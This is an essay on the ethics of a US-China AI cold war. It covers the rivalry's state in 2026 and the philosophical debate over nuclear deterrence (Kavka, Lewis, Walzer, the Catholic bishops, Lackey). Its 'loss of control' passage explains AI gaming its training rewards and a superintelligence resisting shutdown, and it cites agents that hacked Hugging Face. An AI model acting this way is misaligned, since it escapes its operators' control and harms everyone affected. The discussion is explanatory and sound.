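# The ethics of an AI cold war: deterrence, secrecy and escalation between rival states

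## What is meant by an AI cold war?

A cold war is a conflict in which rival states struggle for advantage without fighting each other directly. They use economic pressure, propaganda and spies, and they often back opposite sides in other countries' wars. George Orwell used the phrase in an October 1945 essay on the atomic bomb to describe a "peace that is no peace". In April 1947 Bernard Baruch, an adviser to American presidents, said in a speech that the United States was in a cold war, and the phrase soon became the name of the American–Soviet rivalry that lasted until 1991.

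An AI cold war is a contest between the United States and China, similar in kind to the original Cold War but centred on advanced artificial intelligence. Both governments treat AI as a source of military and economic power, and each restricts the other's supplies. Washington limits sales of advanced chips, and Beijing has limited exports of rare earths, the metals that chipmaking tools need. For four decades during the original Cold War, philosophers, bishops, physicists and officials debated what a state may morally do to prevent a nuclear war, and people who write about AI now draw on their arguments.

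### The phrase and its critics

The expression dates from 2018. In January, Bremmer and Kupchan (2018), in *Risk 3*, listed a "global tech cold war" among the year's risks for their consultancy, Eurasia Group. In October, Ian Bremmer and the journalist Nicholas Thompson wrote in *Wired* about "the AI cold war that threatens us all". They traced the contest to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. They warned that an American strategy built on confrontation would be dangerous, and they wanted the two countries to work together on standards for privacy and the ethical use of AI.

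Many later writers have used the phrase in the same spirit. The journalist Wright (2023), in *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, called a cold war between the two AI powers "a recipe for apocalypse". Others have drawn the opposite lesson from the comparison, that democracies should band together and stay ahead. Chinese authorities use the phrase as a criticism, and in 2021 they said an American industrial policy bill showed cold war, zero-sum thinking. By July 2026 newspapers regularly discussed the question, as in Combs (2026), *Are the US and China entering an AI Cold War?*, where the head of the software company Dataiku worried that firms could end up caught in the middle.

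Critics object to the phrase "AI cold war" for several reasons. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made an early version of one objection. It argued that AI is software and resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a weapon, so many countries will run many overlapping races, with no clear line between civilian and military work. Joanna Bryson and Helena Malikova argued in 2021 that large technology companies may gain from the cold war story, because a government that fears China is less likely to regulate them, and that AI capability is less two-sided than the story implies. Critics also worry that talk of a cold war could help cause one, if each government arms because it has heard that the other is doing so.

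Another objection is that the United States and China are too entangled for the comparison to hold. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little, whereas American and Chinese AI companies buy from each other, hire from the same universities and build on each other's published work. This objection has weakened since 2018 but still has some force. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the US government ordered its civilian agencies in October to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, while Microsoft was offering one of DeepSeek's models to its own cloud customers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that his government wanted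 to "de-risk" and did not want to cut economic ties with China. "AI cold war" is probably best used as a label for the rivalry, and any likeness to the Cold War of 1947–1991 should be checked point by point.

### Who is competing in December 2026

Private companies build the leading AI systems in both countries, whereas government programmes built the first atomic bombs. This difference matters for who is accountable for the systems. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In China, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* distinguishes technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, from a handful of young firms such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of the Chinese companies let anyone download their best models for free. That has made the models popular abroad, including in the United States, but it earns little. China's six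 leading AI companies together take in about a tenth as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Every AI model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many test scores into a single capabilities index. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to that average, because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for a while before release and Chinese companies tend not to.

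The American lead comes partly from computing power. In an estimate cited by ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, another think tank, puts the top American laboratories' computing power at roughly sixteen times that of the Chinese ones. On past trends, that advantage should give them a lead of about thirteen months. The Institute for Progress thinks Chinese laboratories make up about half of this through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

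The apparent size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Global Times cites a Stanford University report that put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between rival answers. Users' votes on everyday questions are a poor guide to performance on hard technical tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, uses an index by the firm Artificial Analysis on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, and the Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, so the change accounts for a little of that gap. The seven-month figure covers a longer period than either measure and is the safer guide.

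In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year. Models without that feature gained 6 points a year. A Chinese laboratory that stays seven months behind is therefore still improving fast, and by the following summer can do most of what American laboratories can do today.

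The governments agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but in November the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. In *The chip war's next battleground*, the historian Chris Miller expects AI supply chains to be the main area of competition. He notes that the trade truce of October 2025 expires in January and that no extension has been agreed.

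### Deterrence, races and control

*Deterrence* means preventing an act by threatening a response that makes it not worth doing. For this to work, the other side has to believe the threat and also believe that it won't be punished if it holds back, because a state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason for restraint.

Nuclear deterrence reached its extreme in *mutual assured destruction*, a condition in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after being attacked first. The United States and the Soviet Union got into this position by dispersing their weapons and hiding many of them, especially in submarines. An attacker could not expect to find every missile, and those that survived would be enough to destroy its cities, so striking first gained nothing. Two governments can be in this position whether or not either chose it as a policy.

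An *arms race* is a build-up in which each side adds to its capabilities because the other does. It can happen even if neither side plans to attack. The usual explanation is the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe and prompt it to respond. Suppose a country builds a missile shield to protect its citizens. The shield weakens its rival's ability to retaliate, which the rival depends on for its own safety, so the rival builds more missiles.

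AI may worsen the dilemma. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI, unlike planes and missiles, is not easy to count, and that tests of a model's abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about which is ahead, and each could even enter a war expecting to win.

Much of the fear concerns AI systems that do not yet exist, or whose existence is disputed. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Later estimates put the date earlier, and a few researchers hold that AGI is already here. *Superintelligence*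 is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some expect it soon after AGI, because AI that can do AI research could help to build a successor even better at that research. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement, factories and ordinary institutions, which are slow.

The word "superintelligence" now has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Chinese president Xi Jinping accepted the term. When Bessent speaks of "SI" in military decisions, he means today's AI.

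Superintelligence in the strict sense matters to strategists because it might give one state a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate every other state. Some analysts fear that such a system could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. That would end mutual assured destruction and leave the state without the system at the other's mercy. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to steal the secrets before the leading state can use its advantage. Rendall and colleagues add that fear alone might do harm, since a government that believes it is about to lose its deterrent has a motive to strike early in a crisis.

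*Loss of control* means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop, a risk with no close nuclear counterpart. It does not require an AI to hate humans. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they like, and a capable system can find unintended ways to collect the reward, or can pursue some other goal that happened to produce the same behaviour in training. There are early signs of this. Rendall and colleagues cite the inquiries into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, and might be clever enough to succeed. The likelihood of this is contested, and Rendall and colleagues grant that nobody can be sure a superintelligence's goals would clash with ours. If it did happen, the winner of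 an AI race would be harmed along with everyone else.

### Three ways of judging

Moral arguments about these dangers fall roughly into three families. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 separates two of them well.

Some people judge an act by its *consequences*, comparing its probable results with those of the alternatives. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War when atomic bombs were dropped on Japan, defended their use this way in 1947. He wrote that an invasion might have caused over a million casualties among American forces alone. Critics who argue that Japan would have surrendered anyway reject his conclusion but also reason from consequences. Consequentialists often disagree because they differ about the facts and the odds.

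Others hold that some acts are always wrong, however good the result. In 1956 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed Oxford University's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, the president who ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She argued that killing innocent people as a means to an end is murder, no matter how many lives it saves, so better estimates of how many people would have died in an invasion would not have changed her judgment. Anyone who holds this view must sometimes accept a worse outcome.

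*Just war theory* is an old body of rules, partly religious in origin, about when a state may fight and how. Two of its rules on conduct recur in the nuclear debate. *Discrimination* forbids attacks on civilians. *Proportionality* forbids causing harm out of scale with the good sought, even where the target is legitimate. A state might want to disable a rival's military data centre by shutting down the power grid that feeds it. The data centre may be a legitimate target, but the grid also powers hospitals and heats homes. The planners therefore have to ask whether they are attacking civilians in order to reach the data centre, and whether the deaths they can foresee are out of scale with what they hope to prevent. The theory thus includes both firm prohibitions and the weighing of harms against benefits, and its adherents argue a good deal about where each applies.

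### The moral questions

Deterrence raises the oldest of these ethical questions. If it would be wrong to kill millions of people in retaliation, is it also wrong to threaten to, even when the threat keeps the peace? And does the answer change when the threat is to wreck a rival's data centres, and few or no deaths are expected?

A government may believe both that advanced AI could escape control and that a rival will build it regardless. Whether the government is then justified in racing to build it first depends partly on whether the rival is really racing, which is disputed.

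Secrecy protects discoveries from an opponent, but it also hides dangers from the public and other scientists. This raises the question of how much a state or company may conceal, and from whom.

Escalation is a step-by-step increase in the violence or scope of a conflict. It can happen without anyone intending it, and faster machines leave less time to stop it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that a human should always take part in major military decisions. Whether that promise means anything depends on what the person knows and has time to do.

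An AI cold war also raises the question of what individuals owe, and to whom. An engineer improves a model, a manager approves its sale to an army, and a president gives an order based on its output. Each does only part of the work and can say that someone else would have done it otherwise.

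## Can it be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do?

During the Cold War, many thoughtful people believed that killing millions of civilians in retaliation would be wrong, yet supported threatening to do it. These two positions are hard to defend together.

Frederick Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes how strategists in the 1950s conceded that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal, and therefore irrational, but still defended threatening one. This raised the problem of whether anyone would believe a threat to commit suicide. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka raised the moral version of the problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), asking whether someone may sincerely intend a retaliation that he knows would be wrong.

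### Kavka's nation N

Kavka's example is a superpower, "nation N", whose rival might attack it or blackmail it with nuclear weapons. N sees the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection. It is confident that the threat will work if it really intends to retaliate, but fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. N knows that it would be wrong to strike back if the rival destroyed it in a surprise attack. Retaliation would punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating the post-war world. It would also kill millions of innocent people and cripple the world's recovery, and the added fallout might wipe out the human race.

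Kavka calls N's predicament a *special deterrent situation*. A defender is in one if he believes, reasonably and correctly, that four things are true:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people should it occur.
- That intention would very likely deter the offence.
- The harm he threatens is very large, and is roughly equal to the harm of the offence or smaller.
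- If the offence happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

He then needs a reason to think that forming the intention is right. He assumes that when an enormous amount of harm is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected results, provided that the aim is to avert a disaster, people will probably suffer serious injustice otherwise, and the chosen course carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. The last condition allows even someone who thinks killing the innocent is always wrong to accept the assumption, since forming an intention does not kill anyone.

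Suppose, to use invented figures, that the rival's attack would kill 100 million people and N's retaliation would kill another 100 million. If N has no intention of retaliating, the chance of an attack over the coming decades is 10 percent. If N does intend to retaliate, the chance is 1 percent. Expected deaths are then 10 million without the intention (10 percent of 100 million) and 2 million with it (1 percent of 200 million). If deterrence fails, the intention doubles the death toll for no benefit, but expected deaths are still much lower with it. When the two harms are equal, the intention lowers expected deaths whenever it cuts the chance of attack by more than half. Whether real deterrence ever had odds like these is much disputed. When Kavka returned to the subject in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he rewrote his condition about the size of the harms to refer directly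 to a calculation of this kind.

### The three paradoxes

The paradoxes are easier to follow with one person in charge, so suppose that N has a president who is both rational and good.

The first paradox is that it would be right for her to form the intention to retaliate, although she knows that retaliating would be wrong. Her situation is defined so that retaliating is wrong, and the figures above are the argument for forming the intention.

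This contradicts the *wrongful intentions principle*, which holds that if an act would be wrong, it is also wrong to intend to do it if certain conditions arise. Kavka thought philosophers from Abelard to Kant had accepted the principle with hardly any argument because it seemed so natural. A man whose murder plan fails only because the victim has a heart attack first is as bad as a murderer. Making the plan conditional hardly helps. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is no better because the neighbour stays polite.

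Kavka replies that intentions usually matter only through the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention also affects what other people do. He calls this an *autonomous effect* because it occurs whether or not anyone carries out the intention. In the president's case, it is nearly the only effect that matters, because if her intention works, it prevents the only circumstances in which she would act on it. She wants to have the intention, but she need not want to retaliate.

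The second paradox is that the president, if she is good and rational, cannot form the intention to retaliate. She sees that she would have conclusive moral reasons not to. If these reasons don't settle the matter for her, she isn't good. If they do settle it but she is disposed to retaliate anyway, she isn't rational. She could pledge to herself that she will retaliate, but on Kavka's view a rational intention has to rest on the person's reasons for doing the thing, and all of hers are against retaliating. A vengeful president could form the intention, so in this situation a vengeful person can do the right thing and a good one can't. This conflicts with the ordinary belief that the right act is whatever a good person would do.

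This leads to the third paradox, that the president ought to try to corrupt herself. She can't form the intention to retaliate by an act of will, but she can try to become a person who would have it. Strategists already knew they could make a doubtful threat believable by leaving it to someone eager to punish or to a machine that fires automatically. Kavka added a third way, leaving it to one's own future self. The president might spend her evenings with generals who constantly talk about revenge, hoping to become vengeful too. If she succeeds, she will care more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka also argues that if the president is already vengeful, it would be wrong for her to reform.

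The philosopher Thomas Nagel called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's integrity incoherent, because a person who does what is justified keeps her integrity. Kavka answers that a person can also lose virtue by starting, for good reasons, a process that ends in a worse character. He admits that the result is disturbing. If a president refuses to corrupt herself and lets the disaster happen, we may suspect that she cares too much about her own purity. If she succeeds in corrupting herself, we wonder how good she was to begin with. We are inclined to admire most a president who sincerely tries to corrupt herself and fails.

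### Can retaliation be rational?

In the 1987 book Kavka reduced the first paradox to three claims that cannot all be true:

1. It would be wrong to retaliate.
2. It is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
3. The wrongful intentions principle is correct.

Anyone who wants to escape has to reject one of them, or show that real deterrence does not fit the description.

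In a 1984 paper that was more about rationality than morality, the philosopher David Gauthier rejected the claim about retaliation. He argued that a rational person assesses whole plans, not single steps. If it was rational to adopt a plan of retaliating should deterrence fail, it is rational to retaliate when it does fail, even though nothing good will come of it. Otherwise, he argued, rational people could never make the threats that would protect them, and would do worse than less rational people who could.

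*Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin, 1985) describes a seller who would accept $100 from a buyer willing to pay up to $150. If the buyer offers $110, the seller may do best by binding herself to refuse anything under $125. If the buyer doesn't budge, she would gain by giving in, but her chance of the higher price depended on her being someone who wouldn't.

In Kavka's counterexample, a billionaire offers you a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you very sick for a day. Suppose you somehow form the intention and receive the money in the morning. You now have no reason to drink the toxin. You gained by having the intention, but it would be silly to act on it. Kavka also suspects that people find Gauthier's view plausible because they are thinking of criminal punishment, where letting one threat lapse weakens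 the next. That reason for carrying out a threat no longer applies after the destruction of one's country, because there are no later threats to protect.

The toxin case seems decisive to me as an objection to retaliation. Even without it, Gauthier's reply to the paradox has the ugly implication that N's president, sitting in the ruins, would be acting rationally in killing 100 million people for a plan that had already failed. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier wrote that he sometimes departed significantly from his 1984 paper. According to Duncan MacIntosh, the early theory treated it as rational to carry out both assurances of cooperation and threats of retaliation, whereas the later one covered only the assurances.

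### Civilians as the means

Most of Kavka's opponents kept the wrongful intentions principle and concluded that forming the intention is wrong. Kavka found many of their examples too easy. One opponent, James Sterba, compared the deterrer to a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. The gunman's threat is wrong even though he will probably never have to fire. But he isn't trying to prevent a grave injustice. If you had stolen the money from him, and taking it back at gunpoint were the only way he could pay for an emergency operation to save his child, it would be much less clear that his threat was wrong.

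Dworkin has a better argument, which uses two imaginary machines. Each can deflect half of all incoming missiles. The "autoretaliator" sends them to targets its owner has chosen, in this case enemy cities. The "bounce-back" device can only return a missile to the place it came from. If the enemy has put its launchers near towns, both machines may kill the same number of civilians. If the enemy then moves its launchers to the desert, the owner of the bounce-back device has no reason to change anything, but the owner of the autoretaliator has to keep aiming at cities, because his plan works by putting civilians in danger.

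Ordinary nuclear deterrence is like the autoretaliator. If the rival dispersed its population, N would have to find new ways to reach it. Dworkin thinks this makes the threat wrong, since it uses innocent people to control their rulers. He also asks how N could defend the threat to those people. The average Soviet citizen would have been safer from American missiles if there had been none. One could answer that fear of nuclear war also protected him from conventional war, but Dworkin doubts that anyone had evidence for this.

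Kavka replied that we often shift risks onto innocent people. Someone trapped in a room with lit dynamite may throw it out of the window, even though it could injure a passer-by. The example doesn't quite undermine Dworkin's distinction, because the person who throws the dynamite would be glad to find the street empty, whereas a deterrer would lose his deterrent if the enemy's cities were empty. But of the policies Dworkin considers, he clearly permits only bluffing and the bounce-back device, which nobody knew how to build. If bluffing fails and the invented figures above are anywhere near right, N would have to accept eight million more expected deaths to avoid wrongdoing.

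Kavka preferred to narrow the wrongful intentions principle so that it no longer covers special deterrent situations. He accepted that there is something wrong with the intention, and with the character of anyone who has it, but denied that this makes it wrong to form the intention. His position is consistent and keeps most of what made the principle attractive, but it does not resolve the other two paradoxes, so a good president still has to try to become a worse person. The exception also applies only to a defender whose beliefs about the danger are correct, and governments are badly placed to judge whether their own beliefs are.

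### Bluffing

The obvious way out is to bluff, threatening retaliation without intending to carry it out. Kavka thought that bluffing would generally be promising and that few real cases would therefore meet his conditions. But he made exceptions for defenders who lie badly, defenders whose opponents know them well, and groups that make decisions collectively, and all three may apply to a government.

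Governments have probably bluffed. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wrote in 1983 that he had privately urged Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that he believed they had accepted his advice. NATO's official policy at the time was to threaten first use if its conventional forces could not stop a Soviet invasion. If McNamara was right, part of that threat was empty, and the public learned of it about twenty years later. That is evidence that a few people can keep such a secret, although it concerns first use rather than retaliation.

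A president who is only bluffing must still make the submarine crews believe the threat, or the bluff will leak. McMahan, who opposes nuclear deterrence on other grounds, used this point in *Deterrence and Deontology* against the argument that deterrence is wrong because it involves a wrongful intention. As Dworkin reports the objection, if it is wrong to intend to use the weapons, it must also be wrong to instill that intention in others. A bluff would then be as bad as a sincere threat, which is absurd, because a bluff carries no risk of use.

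Dworkin has two answers. First, the crews intend to obey orders, as soldiers everywhere do, but that is not the same as intending to retaliate. Second, two things can both be wrong without being equally wrong. For example, firing a six-chamber revolver at a baby is less bad when five chambers are loaded than when all six are.

Both men assume that a bluff carries no risk, but I doubt it. The president may die in the first strike without having told anyone she was bluffing, and her successor would then have working missiles, detailed plans and crews trained to fire. Kavka suggests that a group intends to do something if it has the capability and the plans, and would be likely to carry them out. By that test, a country can intend to retaliate even if its president is bluffing.

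### Lewis and the real world

The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Kavka about the theory. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) held that forming an intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts, and that the first can be right and the second wrong. A missile officer who had formed the paradoxical intention would be his country's benefactor and would also be ready to commit a massacre. Lewis left it to believers in a Last Judgment to combine these into a single verdict on the man, and saw no need to do so himself.

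But he thought that the paradox had nothing to do with the deterrence his country actually practised, because no real president could know, as N does in Kavka's story, that retaliation would be useless. After a nuclear attack the American president would know that there had been many explosions, and roughly where some of them were, but not how much of the country would survive or how many missiles the enemy had left. Surrender might be best, or destroying the enemy's unfired weapons might save what remained of the country.

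So a president can intend to counterattack only if, and only as far as, doing so would be right at the time. Lewis argues that this gives "deterrence galore", because even a strike limited to missile silos would be dreadful and an enemy could never be sure that the Americans would stop there. He adds that Stalin was deterred by a far smaller arsenal.

Kavka and Anthony Kenny, an English philosopher who condemned deterrence, objected that a worse intention must lie in the background, that of answering an all-out attack on cities in kind. Lewis replied that nobody could recognise an all-out attack while it was happening. The Pentagon did have plans for "massive attack options", but he warned against inferring intentions from plans, since planners produce many options that no one means to use. This is less reassuring under Kavka's test for collective intention, which depends on what the organisation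 would probably do.

Kavka also doubted that a more restrained threat would deter as well. Under a policy he called "scrupulous retaliation", a state intends only limited strikes far from population centres. An adversary could defeat this policy by moving valuable targets into cities. It might also deter cautious leaders but fail against a reckless one, who can be hard to recognise, as the democracies' slowness to understand Hitler showed. If the policy made war more likely, it could even leave enemy civilians in more danger than before.

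Lewis's reply seems to me the most successful, because it removes the need for a wicked intention without requiring anyone to lie. But it assumes that an uncertain and limited threat is frightening enough, which looks right for the actual Cold War but is less certain for every future adversary. It also doesn't satisfy the rule of discrimination. Lewis accepted that a counterattack would massacre vast numbers of people who were themselves victims of the Soviet government. He could accept this because he thought that consequences decide the matter once the stakes are high enough, but someone who agrees with Anscombe about murder will not be reassured. The paradox also arises only when the threatened act would be wrong, and sabotaging a rival's AI project may not be wrong.

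### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer granted that the nuclear threat is immoral and defended it anyway. His argument starts from Britain in 1940, when it faced Nazi Germany without a major ally and bombers were its only means of striking back. Walzer thought a Nazi victory would be so terrible, and was so close, that the British could override the ban on attacking civilians and bomb German cities. He called such a situation a *supreme emergency*. By 1942 the danger had receded, and he condemned the bombing after that, which was most of the campaign.

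Walzer thought nuclear weapons had made the emergency permanent. David Hendrickson, in *In Defense of Realism*, quotes his conclusion that carrying out the threat would be so terrible that "the threat seems in comparison to be morally defensible". Kavka looks for an exception to the principle, but Walzer holds that the threat remains wrong even though necessity overrides the principle, so governments have a standing duty to look for a way to stop making it.

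Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, reports the charge that Walzer's supreme emergency exemption is inconsistent with his own attacks on utilitarianism and terrorism. Lund defends Walzer on the ground that the exemption covers only attacks that are necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. That defence works better for 1940 than for deterrence, because a danger that lasts for forty-five years is not imminent in the same sense and is hard to call an emergency. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, asks whether our enemies could use the idea too. In a cold war they surely could, since each side could cite the other's threat as the emergency that excuses its own.

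### The Catholic debate

The Catholic Church had to settle these questions in its official teaching. In June 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence could still be judged morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. The American bishops were already writing a pastoral letter. According to Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, they had earlier been willing to tolerate the possession of nuclear weapons as the lesser of two evils while negotiations continued, but held that "the declared intent to use" them was wrong.

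The letter was the National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace*, adopted on 3 May 1983 by 238 votes to 9. Scott Sagan's *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* quotes its "strictly conditional acceptance" of deterrence as a "transitional strategy". Deterrence could serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, which ruled out the pursuit of superiority and plans for fighting a long nuclear war. The bishops also rejected more accurate weapons as a solution, warning in a passage reprinted by the Catholic Review that such weapons might make escalation more likely, and that many "discriminating" strikes would together kill very large numbers of civilians.

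Kavka thought that the bishops had accepted all three of his incompatible claims without noticing, and he attributed this to the need for consensus in a large body bound by earlier papal statements. In their defense, the bishops rejected any intention to kill civilians as part of deterrence, and they cited the Reagan administration's assurance that the United States did not target the Soviet population as such. They can therefore be read as endorsing something like scrupulous retaliation. But they also noted that American planners had identified sixty military targets in Moscow alone, so their position was consistent only if American policy was much more scrupulous than it appeared.

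Other Catholics thought the letter had avoided the question. The theologian Germain Grisez argued in 1982 that the moral problem with the deterrent was the intent to kill contained in the threat, not the weapons or the aim of deterring. He also refused to call the deterrent a tolerable lesser evil. He developed this argument with John Finnis and Joseph Boyle in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that it is always wrong to intend to kill the innocent, even conditionally, and that the Western deterrent required this intention because it depended on a final threat to destroy cities. They also examined supposedly blameless versions of deterrence, including bluffing, and concluded that they were evasions.

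They would reply to Kavka that the ban covers choices as well as acts, so it doesn't matter that the risk of doing evil is small, because the president has already chosen it. This position is coherent, and they were honest about its drawbacks. *Just Say No*, a hostile review in Crisis Magazine, grants that they accepted that deterrence had helped to prevent a war. They also believed that morality "requires the West to oppose the Soviets", in words quoted by The New York Review of Books. They still concluded that the West should give up its deterrent, whatever the Soviet Union did. James Turner Johnson, a historian of just war thinking, called the book so compelling "that it hardly matters that it is wrong". He objected that the immunity of non-combatants developed historically, largely for prudential reasons, and that the book confused it with an absolute command not to kill the innocent.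 His objection weakens their appeal to the just war tradition, but it doesn't affect anyone who accepts the absolute command for its own sake.

The Vatican has since moved toward rejecting nuclear deterrence. Catholic bishops had accepted it as a stage on the way to disarmament, but the nuclear states kept their weapons after the Cold War ended. In 2006 Pope Benedict XVI called reliance on nuclear weapons "baneful" and "completely fallacious", as quoted in the Jesuit magazine America. Pope Francis went further in November 2017, when he condemned both the threat to use them and their possession, and in Hiroshima two years later he called possession immoral. One of his reasons in 2017 was the risk that a weapon might go off by mistake, an objection that would apply even if every nuclear power were bluffing.

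## Can the benefits of deterrence justify its risks?

Kavka assumed that when enormous harm is at stake, a state should do whatever has the best expected results. Someone who agrees can set intentions aside and ask whether keeping nuclear weapons has the best expected results. Utilitarians, who judge a policy by its total effect on everyone's welfare, disagreed about this throughout the 1980s.

### Lackey's case against deterrence

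In *Immoral Risks* (1985), the American philosopher Douglas Lackey summarised an argument he had first made in his 1982 article "Missiles and Morals". He compared two policies for the United States, continuing nuclear deterrence and giving up its nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Deterrence might end in a nuclear war between the two countries, and disarmament might end in a Soviet nuclear attack on a country that could not strike back. Lackey estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people. Deterrence would therefore save lives only if it made war more than fifteen times less likely than an attack would be after disarmament, and he did not believe that it did.

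In the invented figures for nation N, deterrence cut the risk of attack tenfold and reduced expected deaths from 10 million to 2 million. That benefit depends on how many people a war under deterrence would kill. If it killed 1.5 billion, fifteen times as many as an attack on a disarmed N, expected deaths with deterrence would be 15 million, more than the 10 million without it.

Fifteen isn't an absurd figure. A country without missiles gives an attacker no silos to destroy, and a small attack might be enough to make it surrender. Scientists also proposed in 1983 that smoke from a large nuclear war could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter", which would kill people far from the fighting. But the comparison counts only deaths. Lackey thought these mattered most and dealt separately with the fear that the Soviet Union would blackmail a disarmed America. Anyone who thinks Soviet domination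 would have been nearly as bad as a nuclear war will want to include the risk of it in the main calculation.

### Kavka's rule for unknown odds

Kavka had taken a different approach in a 1980 paper on deterrence and rational choice. He described a superpower as choosing between a smaller risk of a graver disaster, nuclear war, and a greater risk of a lesser one, domination by its rival. The usual method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. William Seager's *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?* (1984) explains that Kavka rejected this method because people have some idea which policy makes which disaster more likely, but no reliable figure for the probability of nuclear war.

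Another method, maximin, is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, whatever the probabilities. The worst outcome here is a full-scale nuclear war, which needs two armed sides, so maximin would favour disarmament even if disarmament made Soviet domination nearly certain and deterrence made war extremely unlikely. Kavka rejected maximin too. He proposed that someone who knows only which option is more likely to end in disaster should choose the other one. On this principle, a utilitarian may practise deterrence if it is less likely to lead to war than disarmament is to lead to domination.

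The rule of choosing the option less likely to end in disaster is sensible when the possible disasters are similarly bad. Suppose one operation carries a small risk of death and another carries a larger risk of permanent paralysis, and the surgeon can't put numbers on either risk. Many patients would choose the first operation.

Lackey and Kavka disagree about how much we know. Lackey thinks we can judge whether one risk is more than fifteen times smaller than the other, whereas Kavka thinks we can only say which is smaller. They also disagree about how much worse one disaster is than the other. Kavka's position is weaker here, because his rule lets us risk a much worse disaster if it is slightly less likely, which is hard to accept if nuclear war could end the human race. *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (McMahan, 1986) argues that we should reduce the chance of the very bad outcome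 even if a less bad one becomes more likely. If extinction is a serious possibility, McMahan's advice seems better than Kavka's.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

Deterrence is a bet that states repeat every year. Let p be the probability that it fails in a given year. If p stays the same and one year's result doesn't affect the next, the chance that deterrence holds for n years in a row is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

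| Risk of failure each year | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 39 percent | 63 percent | 99 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 0.5 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent |

Matthew Rendall, a political scientist who also co-wrote the paper on the triple risk of an AI race, argues in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022) that nuclear war is only a matter of time unless something changes. He thinks the yearly risk is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. He compares the situation to a city with ten murders a year, where nobody can predict the next murder but everyone can be confident that there will be one.

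The best-known reply came from Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on nuclear policy in the Carter administration. According to Kirkus Reviews, Nye accused opponents of nuclear weapons such as the writer Jonathan Schell of a gambler's fallacy, noting that many arms races since 1850 had not led to war. He later stressed in Diplomatic Courier's *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* that the probabilities of nuclear war are interdependent because they come from human interactions. Unlike the result of a coin toss, the risk of war can depend on what happened before, because a badly frightened government may become more careful.

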